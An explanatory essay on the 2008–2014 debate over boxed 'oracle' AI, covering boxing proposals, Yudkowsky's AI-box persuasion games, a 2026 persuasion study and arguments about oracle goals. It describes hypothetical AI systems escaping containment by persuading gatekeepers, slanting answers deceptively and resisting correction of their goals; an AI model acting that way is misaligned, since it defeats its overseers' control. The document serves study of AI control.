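# Boxed oracles as a route to friendly AI: proposals and criticism, 2008 to 2014

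## The plan and the ideas behind it

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. Between about 2008 and 2014, a small circle of philosophers, programmers and bloggers argued over whether such a system could help with a problem they foresaw: how to build machines far more capable than people and stay in control of them. A recurring proposal was to build an oracle first, shut it off from the world, and then ask it how to build an AI that could safely act on its own.

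The participants had in mind a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it is clever in only one narrow domain. Many participants also took seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that follows when an AI repeatedly improves its own design. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued for it in the 1960s on the grounds that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones again.

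Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The condition contains the basic idea of the later plan, that the machine would explain how to control it.

The planners hoped to end up with a Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, coined the term for an AI whose goals keep it from harming people even when it is far more capable than they are. Writers today would call it an aligned AI.

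### Four steps and four premises

The plan has no single author, but Bostrom came close to stating it in a question he once put to Yudkowsky. Would it make sense to build an AI that only answered questions, and then ask it their questions about Friendly AI? Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a blog post of 1 June 2008, *The Rhythm of Disagreement*. Spelled out, the plan runs like this:

1. Build an AI that is better than people at research and that does nothing except answer questions.
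2. Confine it, so that its answers are the only thing that gets out.
3. Ask it for the design of an AI that can safely act on its own.
4. Check the design and, if it holds up, build it.

The system in step one is the oracle. The system produced in step four would be either a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, or a sovereign, which pursues broad, long-range goals without waiting for commands. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the three types. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes genies and sovereigns as obviously dangerous, while oracles at least look benign. The plan is attractive because people would start with the benign-looking kind and have its help with the others.

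The second step is boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside only through a chosen channel, usually a text screen. The Oxford paper describes a hypothetical computer with no moving parts inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), perhaps buried in a concrete bunker. Writers of the period often used "oracle" and "AI in a box" interchangeably, but "oracle" refers to what a system does, while "box" refers to what its surroundings let it do. A boxed AI might answer questions only because it has no other way to reach anyone.

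The plan can succeed only if four conditions hold. The box must contain the AI (containment). The AI's answer must not be slanted to serve the machine at the expense of the people asking (honesty). Those people must be able to tell a safe design from one that merely looks safe (checking). And they must finish before someone else builds a dangerous AI without these precautions (time). This list is the reference's own, but writers of the period argued about every item on it, though not under these names.

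Step one needs no premise beyond the other four. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that a machine needs goals even to answer questions, which is a serious point about what an oracle would be. For the plan's purposes, though, stray goals do damage either by getting the machine out of the box or by distorting what it tells people, and the premises about containment and honesty already cover both cases.

Doubts about containment are older than the plan. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Bostrom similarly worried in 2003 that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text interface,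 might persuade its handlers to release it. In both scenarios, the machine can escape through what it tells people, even if the barriers have no technical flaw. Since the plan's purpose is to get advice from the oracle, a dishonest oracle can use that advice to escape.

Checking a design and trusting the oracle that produced it can partly substitute for each other. If people could verify a design completely, they would reject whatever a dishonest oracle sent, so it could do little more than waste their time. If they could be certain the oracle was honest, they would hardly need to check its work. But they may be able to do neither. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, compared modern civilisation to "people casting spells that they couldn't have written themselves", with politicians in charge of nuclear weapons they could not have invented. People using a superintelligence's design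 for a superintelligent agent would be in a similar position. Checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it, though, and the plan's defenders need that to be true of such a design.

A tighter box also makes the oracle less useful. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that an oracle with only three possible replies ("yes", "no" and "undetermined") would need much longer to talk its way out. It would also need very long to convey a design, because each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A design that fills one megabyte would take some five million questions. Getting a long technical document from the oracle therefore requires a wider channel, which gives up part of the protection.

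The time premise depends on people outside the project. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. A reader who commented under *Dreams of Friendliness* made a similar argument about oracles: advice that people must carry out affects the world slowly, and a team that insists on it may find that someone with a different strategy has already built an army of robots. Another reader fairly answered that if researchers can cooperate on Friendly AI at all, they can also agree to build only oracles, though this replaces a technical problem with a political one.

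How much of a lead the careful team would need depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. Bostrom considered it possible that this step would take days rather than years. If so, a rival three months behind could overtake a team that had spent those three months checking a design.

### Why the plan appealed

The alternative was to write down what a superintelligence should want, and to get it right. Writers of the period usually pictured this as choosing a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the AI tries to make as high as it can. Since outcomes are uncertain, the AI weighs them by probability. For each action *a* open to it, it works out

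EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's number. It then takes the action with the highest total. Anything the designers left out of U counts for nothing in that sum, however much they cared about it.

The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in the goal system and builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It need not hate anyone to do this, because people and their cities figure in its utility function only as material or obstacles.

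The team also could not expect to fix the mistake afterwards. An AI that wants paperclips can predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change. Bostrom took comfort in the same reasoning, since it implies that an AI that starts out friendly has reason to stay friendly. But it also makes it very important to get the goal right on the first attempt, especially if the first superintelligence has no rival able to stop it.

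Nobody knew how to write a good goal for an AI. The best-known attempt of those years was Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and should act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. That mistake is easy to correct, but the problem would be harder if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers and the question were what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of learning before he could answer, different courses of learning would lead him to different code, and today's Fred might not recognise the person who finally wrote it.

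Yudkowsky used "something complicated" as a placeholder for the procedure that would carry out this extrapolation, and listed properties it ought to have. He considered choosing a goal only moderately difficult, and thought it harder to design a framework for holding a goal without wiping out the human species by default. He added that growing computing power helps people who build AI by trial and error but does not help with Friendly AI, so delay alone would not bring a solution closer.

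By comparison, "answer questions" looked simple to specify. Yudkowsky reported that people who came up with the oracle idea on their own usually began by saying that such a machine would need no goals and so would not have to be Friendly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) were more cautious. In *Thinking inside the box*, they turned to oracles because solving the general problem of a superintelligence with flawed goals had "proven to be considerably harder than expected", and a narrower system might be a more manageable case.

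*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the most developed version of the small-goal argument. It argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values and call the result safe, but they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper relates this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of information. Human values take a long description, and a safe oracle can be specified without most of it, so a safe general AI should be many orders of magnitude harder to specify than a safe oracle. The paper does not present this as a literal measurement.

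This argument is fairly persuasive as a case for building an oracle and stopping there, but weaker as a case for the four-step plan. In step three somebody has to ask the oracle for a safe agent, and the groups that agreed about the oracle will disagree again about what the agent should protect and promote. The request therefore has to specify the values that the designers kept out of the oracle. Even a sentence that everyone agrees on is hard to write as code. "Answers accurately" is short in English partly because English speakers know what counts as an answer, and a program would have to contain that knowledge too.

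A supporter of the plan could reply that the oracle can help with the values as well. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would outdo people at ethics, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. People could ask it to estimate how they would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it carefully and at great length, and to work out what they meant by a badly worded request. This is perhaps the plan's deepest appeal, because people could get the machine's help with the hardest question in the field. Bostrom still thought that designers had to take care over the machine's own top goal. In the same paper he wanted that goal to be friendliness, and he put little trust in confinement.

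Supporters of boxing also had a more modest argument, which does not depend on how short the specification is. An AI with access to factories could escape in many ways that nobody has thought of. The Oxford paper argues that taking the factories away removes those routes, even if the AI can still try to talk its way out. On this view, an imperfect box is still worth having because it makes escape harder.

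### Where the debate took place

Two organisations were central to the argument. The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's 2004 essay from San Francisco and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford, where Bostrom worked with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The 2012 article by Armstrong and colleagues was peer-reviewed, which was unusual in this debate, and appeared in *Minds and Machines*.

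Most of the remaining discussion took place on blogs. Yudkowsky wrote his 2008 posts for Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 the discussion moved to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of it. Objections arrived in the comments, often under nicknames, and an author might concede or sharpen a point there without ever revising the post. LessWrong's wiki credits Bostrom with the name "oracle" and describes the idea as a regularly proposed solution to the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had little patience with most people who proposed it, but he made an exception for Bostrom. In a comment under *Dreams of Friendliness*, he wrote that because Bostrom thought the concept might be important, he reconsidered it every year or so and asked himself how much safety it would provide.

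## The AI-box experiments

Vinge and Bostrom both worried that a confined superintelligence would talk its keepers into releasing it. Many people who favoured a box found this hard to believe, because a keeper can always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky began to test this with people who felt sure they could refuse. He played the AI, and the doubter played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum.

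In the mailing-list message *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) named the first two gatekeepers as Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both of whom had let him out of the box.

### The rules

For those two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for later games, and said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both earlier games.

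The AI player may say anything, true or false, but cannot offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so tricking him into typing "You are out" does not count. The AI player also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or grants a limited internet connection, even though a real AI could use either to escape.

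The gatekeeper must stay in the conversation for the agreed time. He can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character to do so. He alone decides whether to release it, and he cannot consult friends or make the AI face a committee. He also cannot get rid of the AI player by demanding something that a human cannot simulate. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both then treat the cure as real. The AI player also supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code.

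Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied that readers would only tell themselves that the arguments would not have worked on them. He also wrote that the experiment differed from role-playing for fun, in which players want both sides to have a fair chance. If the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, he wrote, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

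### Five games, three releases

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky got out of the box in three of five attempts, and mentions a $10 reward for gatekeepers who kept him in. The count is correct, but only the first game had a $10 stake. Yudkowsky disclosed the last three games in October 2008 and had never added them to his page of rules.

| Date | Stake | Outcome |
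|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in the box | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in the box | Released |
| Disclosed October 2008 | Thousands of dollars, which the gatekeeper pays if he releases the AI | Released |
| Disclosed October 2008 | As above | Not released |
| Disclosed October 2008 | As above | Not released |

In the earlier games, Russell and McFadzean gave up a few dollars by releasing the AI. The later gatekeepers approached Yudkowsky and offered to pay him sums such as $5,000 if he could persuade them. He thought they were curious rather than truly convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose. He stopped after two defeats in a row because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

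Yudkowsky won both games with trivial stakes and one of the three with large ones. The gatekeeper who released him in the high-stakes game later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. That would explain why Yudkowsky won less often when the stakes were large, though with only five games the difference could easily be chance.

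Others have since played the game, and a few have published accounts. In September 2013 Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. He also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote his own variant. By the end of that year he put his record at three wins and three losses, which is consistent with his reports if he counted only his games as the AI. He thought he might have won one of the lost games if the gatekeeper had not had to leave when the time was up, since the rules let play continue as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.

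*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a later account from the gatekeeper's side. The players shared a home and had no money at stake, and the gatekeeper had believed from the start that a real superintelligence could break out. The game was therefore a poor test of Yudkowsky's claim, which concerned people who were certain they could keep the AI in the box. These reports also come from people who chose to write about their games, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

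### From a game to a real gatekeeper

In July 2002 Yudkowsky gave the experiment a narrow purpose. People kept telling him that they could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would convince them against their will, and he wanted to show that they were wrong. One release is enough to show this, even though two gatekeepers refused to release the AI. A gatekeeper's certainty that no argument could move him provides little security if another human can persuade him in a single evening.

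Yudkowsky's supporters usually draw a broader conclusion, that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI out, a superintelligence can too. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests thinking of an oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. It also argues that a gatekeeper's altruism would be no defence, since the oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease.

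This inference assumes that a superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as Yudkowsky, which is hard to deny given what the word means. It also assumes that a real gatekeeper would not be much harder to persuade than the people who played the game, and the evidence for this is thin. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only with people who advocated a box and could not imagine being persuaded. This was a sensible way to find people who held the view he wanted to refute, but it did not select trained guards. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five would give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 per cent for the true release rate.

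Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. One gatekeeper wrote on LessWrong that nobody had used cheap tricks and that both players had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the rules. Garret, a commenter who said he was playing the conspiracy theorist, asked how readers could know that this was true, or that the writer was the person who had played. Readers could not verify either point, and without transcripts they also cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to something a real AI could use. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his own page.

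The stakes also differ, since a player who releases the AI loses some money, whereas a real gatekeeper might doom everyone and should therefore be far more careful. But a real AI might have a real cure for cancer, so refusing to release it could also be very harmful. The rules help the AI player by letting them decide how a trial of the cure turned out, whereas a real gatekeeper could give it to patients and see what happened. They also help the gatekeeper, because a real AI would not need anyone's willing consent and could use the tricks that the rules exclude.

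Under one of those exclusions, a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint from the AI has not lost the game, yet the oracle plan consists of accepting a blueprint from the machine and building what it describes. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse, with a third party judging whether it had done so. That would have been closer to the plan, but he said he did not have time for such complicated versions and left them to others.

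Critics of the experiment object that no sensible project would let one person hold an open-ended conversation with a superintelligence and also have the power to release it. A project could require several people to be present and a large majority to approve any release. Yudkowsky's list of untried variants includes such committees, as well as a gatekeeper who has the physical ability but not the right to free the AI. In a message of July 2002 he predicted that some people would still argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, and wrote that all this is moot if one can clearly demonstrate that people cannot keep the AI in. His games did not demonstrate that for a group. A committee is presumably harder to persuade than one person, though nobody has measured by how much.

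In 2002, Yudkowsky used the AI-box experiments to answer people who planned to keep an AI in its box until it convinced them that it was Friendly. That plan requires someone who listens to the AI's case and has the power to release it. The oracle plan never requires anyone to release the oracle, so a project could do without a release procedure. But its staff still have to read the oracle's answers and act on them, and an oracle that can persuade them to build a dangerous design could do harm without leaving the box. For this reason, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered limits on what an oracle may say in their 2012 article. Paul Christiano had described two schemes in 2010 in which no human reads the output.

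A project can also lose control of an oracle without the oracle persuading anyone. The Oxford paper warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

A defender of Yudkowsky's conclusion can argue that it holds even if an AI rarely persuades its gatekeeper. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of success in any one conversation, and the conversations are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the AI. If the staff shut it down the first time they catch it trying, it has only one attempt and may decide against making it.

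On balance, the games are a good reason not to rely on one person's resolve, but they are only weak evidence against boxing itself. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the high-stakes game largely agreed. He thought the game provided only a bit of evidence, and he still supported boxing as a low-effort precaution that he expected to work better with modestly superintelligent systems.

### How much an isolated mind could learn

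Colin Hales, a member of the mailing list, had raised a different doubt. He remarked that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. An AI that had always been boxed might not know enough about people to persuade them.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, posted on 22 May 2008, bears on this doubt because it puts humanity in the position of the boxed AI. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The flickering delivers 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and stops after about six weeks.

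People notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the groups form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. They work out that the grid is probably a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. Ten years later a second picture arrives in which some of the objects have moved, and physicists start to guess the laws of motion. They use the third picture to correct their theory, and by the fifth they can predict nearly everything they see.

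Much later they realise that the senders are rather stupid beings with tentacles, who are running our universe as a simulation and trying to teach its inhabitants the word for "rock". The people hide how much they know. When the senders finally show them how to reply, they talk their way onto the senders' internet, learn the biochemistry of the outside world and trick somebody there into mixing the chemicals for their first tiny machines. This takes three days of the senders' time and half a billion years of ours, so the people in the story are some 60 billion times faster than the senders, compared with a factor of a million in Vinge's example.

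People had told Yudkowsky that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agreed, but thought the limit was far higher than they imagined. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so *n* bits can at best single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. For the first picture in the story, 2ⁿ has more than a million digits. He claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam as an apple fell would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not yet favour it over Newton's theory.

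The story illustrates this claim but cannot be evidence for it. To reach the theoretical limit, a mind would have to try every computable explanation of the data and weight each one by its simplicity, which Yudkowsky says would take infinite computing power. A real machine would fall short by some unknown amount. The apple is also a favourable example, because the laws of physics are short. Facts about human beings depend on a long evolutionary history and many details of culture, so a few frames of video reveal much less about what would persuade a particular gatekeeper. Even in the story, the prisoners exchange messages with their keepers before trying to persuade them.

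However, this weakness in the analogy does not help the oracle plan much. An oracle that is meant to say what a Friendly AI should look like has to know a great deal about people, and its builders would have to supply that knowledge. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that an oracle can also deduce a lot from the questions it is asked, and that people cannot calculate how much.

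### Persuasion measured on a larger scale

The persuasive power of a machine was a matter of conjecture when Yudkowsky ran his experiments, but researchers have since measured it. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In three of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI trying to raise that rating, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

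The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best tenth of the entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who moved opinions by 8.3 points. The debaters had voted on which topics to use, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions of practising against the AI and studying its replies, they moved opinions by 9.7 points. No individual human persuader in these comparisons had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

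In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

These systems fall well short of the superintelligence the planners had in mind, so the results support one half of the inference from Yudkowsky's games, that a machine can be more persuasive than very good human persuaders through text alone. They are much weaker evidence on whether a gatekeeper would give way. The participants had not resolved to resist, nobody had told them whether they were talking to a machine, and no disaster would follow if they changed their minds. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is also a much smaller effect than getting someone to do the one thing he has promised not to do. The donations were actions rather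 than changes of opinion, but they were small and harmless.

The AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations. Such fading would do little to protect a project with a boxed AI, because the gatekeeper would only have to stay persuaded long enough to let the AI out.

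The finding most useful to defenders of boxing is that limiting the length and speed of a machine's messages seems to make it less persuasive. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the different groups this number was closely related to persuasive effect. But the limits brought these systems down only to the level of skilled humans, and Yudkowsky was typing at human speed when three gatekeepers released him.

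In the experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. The participants were members of the public in a 15-minute chat. Specialists checking an oracle's design would have months, but they would still need a way to catch false claims that does not depend on how trustworthy the oracle seems.

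## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument against oracles

Yudkowsky's post *Dreams of Friendliness*, published on 31 August 2008, addressed people who trusted an oracle because they thought a machine built only to answer questions would have no reason to do harm. The AI-box games had instead tested people who trusted a gatekeeper. The post continued one from the day before about plans for safe AI that sound fine in English but fail on inspection, such as rewarding an AI whenever people smile. LessWrong readers were still linking to *Dreams of Friendliness* in new threads about oracles in 2011 and 2012.

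Yudkowsky spends most of the post explaining why an oracle would be hard to build. In one short passage, he also argues against asking an oracle for the design of a Friendly AI, and the four-step plan depends on whether he is right about that.

### Why an oracle needs goals

Yudkowsky argued that an oracle, contrary to the common view, needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose which information to gather, pick out what matters in its data, find a good answer among all possible answers, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough to do these things well. Very few of the possible ways to fill a computer's memory would produce superintelligent answers, so a machine that produces them must be steering towards a very small target. He did not mind if people preferred another word to "goal", as long as they admitted that powerful steering was necessary.

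Yudkowsky thought people overlooked this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who replies "7:30" when asked the time wanted to answer, though she does not notice wanting anything. She also turned her head, a skill she learned as an infant, and looked at a watch she had bought.

The goal of answering questions leads to subgoals, some of which could be unwelcome. A carelessly specified oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that it can answer quickly, using few resources.

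A later commenter objected that some machines do only one thing because they cannot do anything else. A kettle boils water, and Google's search engine is a complicated machine for searching, not a general problem-solver under orders to search. This is a good reply for kettles and search engines, but it is harder to apply to an oracle that must invent something its builders do not understand, because they cannot restrict it in advance to the steps the invention will require.

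Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a more concrete proposal in the comments. His oracle would combine all its data into one enormous probability distribution, which people could examine for answers, for instance by looking up how probable one event is given another. The program would update the distribution and then halt. Legg compared it to the file-compression program GZIP running on an absurdly large computer. Better predictions give shorter files, because an ideal code uses log₂(1/*P*) bits for a message of probability *P*. He saw nothing in his oracle that would try to get information or develop subgoals.

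Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent predictor would have to invent and run programs that describe its surroundings. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, its model might contain a working unfriendly AI. A search through possible programs might also find one that predicts very well because it contains a self-improving AI, or because it has hacked the machine's internet connection.

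Legg accepted that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, but he had in mind something simpler, such as an advanced form of context tree weighting, a method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols just before it. When Yudkowsky asked whether this could infer Newton's laws, Legg guessed that it could not, though a different statistical method might approximate their effect. He thought such a machine could still make money in financial markets. It may well be safe, but a machine that cannot infer Newton's laws could not design a Friendly AI either.

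Nobody in the thread could say exactly where the danger begins. A commenter called Vladimir argued that even a predictor would want more computing power, then admitted that his understanding had important gaps. He guessed that an AI becomes dangerous once it models its own hardware and the outside world as parts of the same computation, because using outside matter is then another way to get the answer. Legg found this intuitive and thought the difference between harmless and invasive systems might be very small. Yudkowsky had given good reasons to think that a capable oracle must carry out a powerful search, but the claim that this search would reach beyond the box rested on guesses like Vladimir's.

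Self-improvement makes the problem harder. Yudkowsky argued that the oracle has to be able to change itself a billion times and still do nothing except answer questions. If each change independently has a probability *p* of spoiling the goal, the probability that the goal is intact after *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 99 per cent chance that it is intact after a billion changes, *p* can be no more than about one in a hundred billion. A project could forbid the oracle to modify itself, but then people would have to write a superhuman researcher unaided.

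### Why a machine cannot avoid affecting the world

Someone who accepts that an oracle needs a goal may suggest that its goal should be to affect the world only through its answers. In the version Yudkowsky discussed, the utility function assigns infinite negative utility to any other effect. He called the suggestion silly but said he had heard people make it.

No physical machine can meet this goal. When the AI thinks, electrons move through its transistors, and if it has a hard drive, the read/write head moves too. The head's movement changes its gravitational pull on everything nearby. Yudkowsky claimed that this could shift objects outside the computer by whole neutron diameters, and a rough calculation supports him. If a part of mass *m* moves a short distance *d* directly away from a free object at distance *r*, the object's acceleration changes by about 2*Gmd*/*r*³, where *G* is the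 gravitational constant. If one gram moves one centimetre, an object a metre away shifts by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres in two seconds, which is more than the diameter of a neutron (about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres). One reader added that programmers could once make large hard drives move across the floor.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a disturbance as small as a neutron's width can grow into a large one. More importantly, the proposed goal makes no exception for small effects. The AI weighs each outcome's utility by its probability, and any positive probability times minus infinity is minus infinity. If every available action carries some chance of a forbidden effect, every action gets the same total. The goal then doesn't rank answering a question above any other action, and the AI's behaviour depends on incidental details of its programming.

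The obvious repair is to make the penalty large but finite. If it is a fixed amount *N* for an effect of any size, the AI incurs it whatever it does, so it ranks its options just as it would with no penalty. A useful penalty has to grow with the size of the effect, so that it is tiny for moving a drive head and large for building a robot. The designers then need a way to measure effects, and they have to decide how to treat a small push that eventually changes the path of a hurricane. They might count only effects that the AI can foresee. Yudkowsky's example shows that "no effects" is much harder to specify than it sounds, but it does not rule out such a measure.

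Even a perfect measure would exempt the effects of the oracle's answers, since people want those effects, so it would not stop an oracle from causing harm through what it tells people.

### What the programmers meant

The full instruction would have to be something like this: affect the outside world only by answering the programmers' questions in the way they meant them. Yudkowsky objected that physics contains no basic objects called "programmer" or "question", and that "the way the programmers meant them" is not a natural category. A week earlier, in *Magical Categories*, he had called a category unnatural if its boundary "depends sensitively on your complicated values".

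Yudkowsky took his example from Bill Hibbard, who had proposed teaching an AI to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then basing its values on that. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at recognising expressions would certainly not be fooled by those. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would not have to be fooled to do this. It could easily tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but its training examples would not settle whether the molecular smiley counts as a smile, because nobody had thought to include one.

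He supported this by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are *N* = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images. A concept divides these images into examples and non-examples, so there are 2ᴺ possible concepts. After the learner has seen *k* different labelled images, 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ concepts still fit the labels, and *k* is always tiny compared with *N*. The learner's choice among them depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how people do.

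An oracle would face the same difficulty in learning what counts as a good answer. Its training examples might never settle whether a true answer is acceptable if it leaves a false impression or changes what the programmers want.

The count proves only that examples cannot determine a concept by themselves. A learner with suitable tendencies may still generalise much as people do, and later language models suggest that this happens more readily than many readers of *Magical Categories* would have expected. After training on large amounts of human writing, these models can explain that someone who wants people to smile is not asking for microscopic smiley faces. Machines can evidently learn the boundaries of many such concepts without anyone writing them down, but a machine that can describe a boundary correctly may still have a goal that ignores it.

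Yudkowsky wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that making an oracle work as its designers imagine is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". He did not claim that an oracle was impossible, and his description leaves open the possibility that making one work is a smaller problem than building a Friendly AI that acts in the world.

### Asking for the code of a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's argument against the stepping-stone plan is that building an oracle is not a smaller problem than building Friendly AI, at least if the oracle can help with Friendly AI. His central term, "FAI-complete", adapts the older programmers' slang "AI-complete". The Jargon File, a glossary of that slang, defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it presupposes human-level AI. Its examples are vision and natural language, which look like separate tasks but seem to need a great deal of context and intelligence. By analogy,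 LessWrong's wiki entry *FAI-complete* defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it amounts to creating Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to any oracle that people could ask, in plain English, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", presumably meaning one that would answer correctly. He saw this as a common pattern, in which a clever proposal seems to avoid the hard part of Friendly AI, which is actually hidden in its second step. If he was right, a team that had finished such an oracle would already have done the work it hoped the oracle would do.

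An oracle contains the solution by the time it prints the correct code, but the objection succeeds only if the builders need the solution before they switch the oracle on. A calculator, for example, can produce the product of two large numbers that none of its builders ever multiplied.

The builders of a calculator know the rules of multiplication. The builders of a chess computer cannot predict its moves, but they can tell it what checkmate is. Nobody could tell an oracle what "the right thing" is in that way. The oracle would have to work it out from evidence about people, and its builders would have to make sure that it was working out what they meant.

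A defender of the plan can reply that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A superintelligence that understands people well will know what they value, much as a historian can know what a religion forbids without belonging to it. An oracle only needs to know human values and report them accurately, while a Friendly AI has to act on them. If it is much easier to give a machine the goal of reporting accurately than to give it the full range of human values, the builders of an oracle avoid a large part of the work. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine the idea that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe agent in their 2012 analysis.

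This reply does address the claim that the oracle must already be a Friendly AI, but the builders have to write the oracle's first goal in code before the machine understands them, and they cannot ask the finished oracle how to write it. If they make a small mistake, the oracle may later understand exactly what they meant and still have no reason to correct itself.

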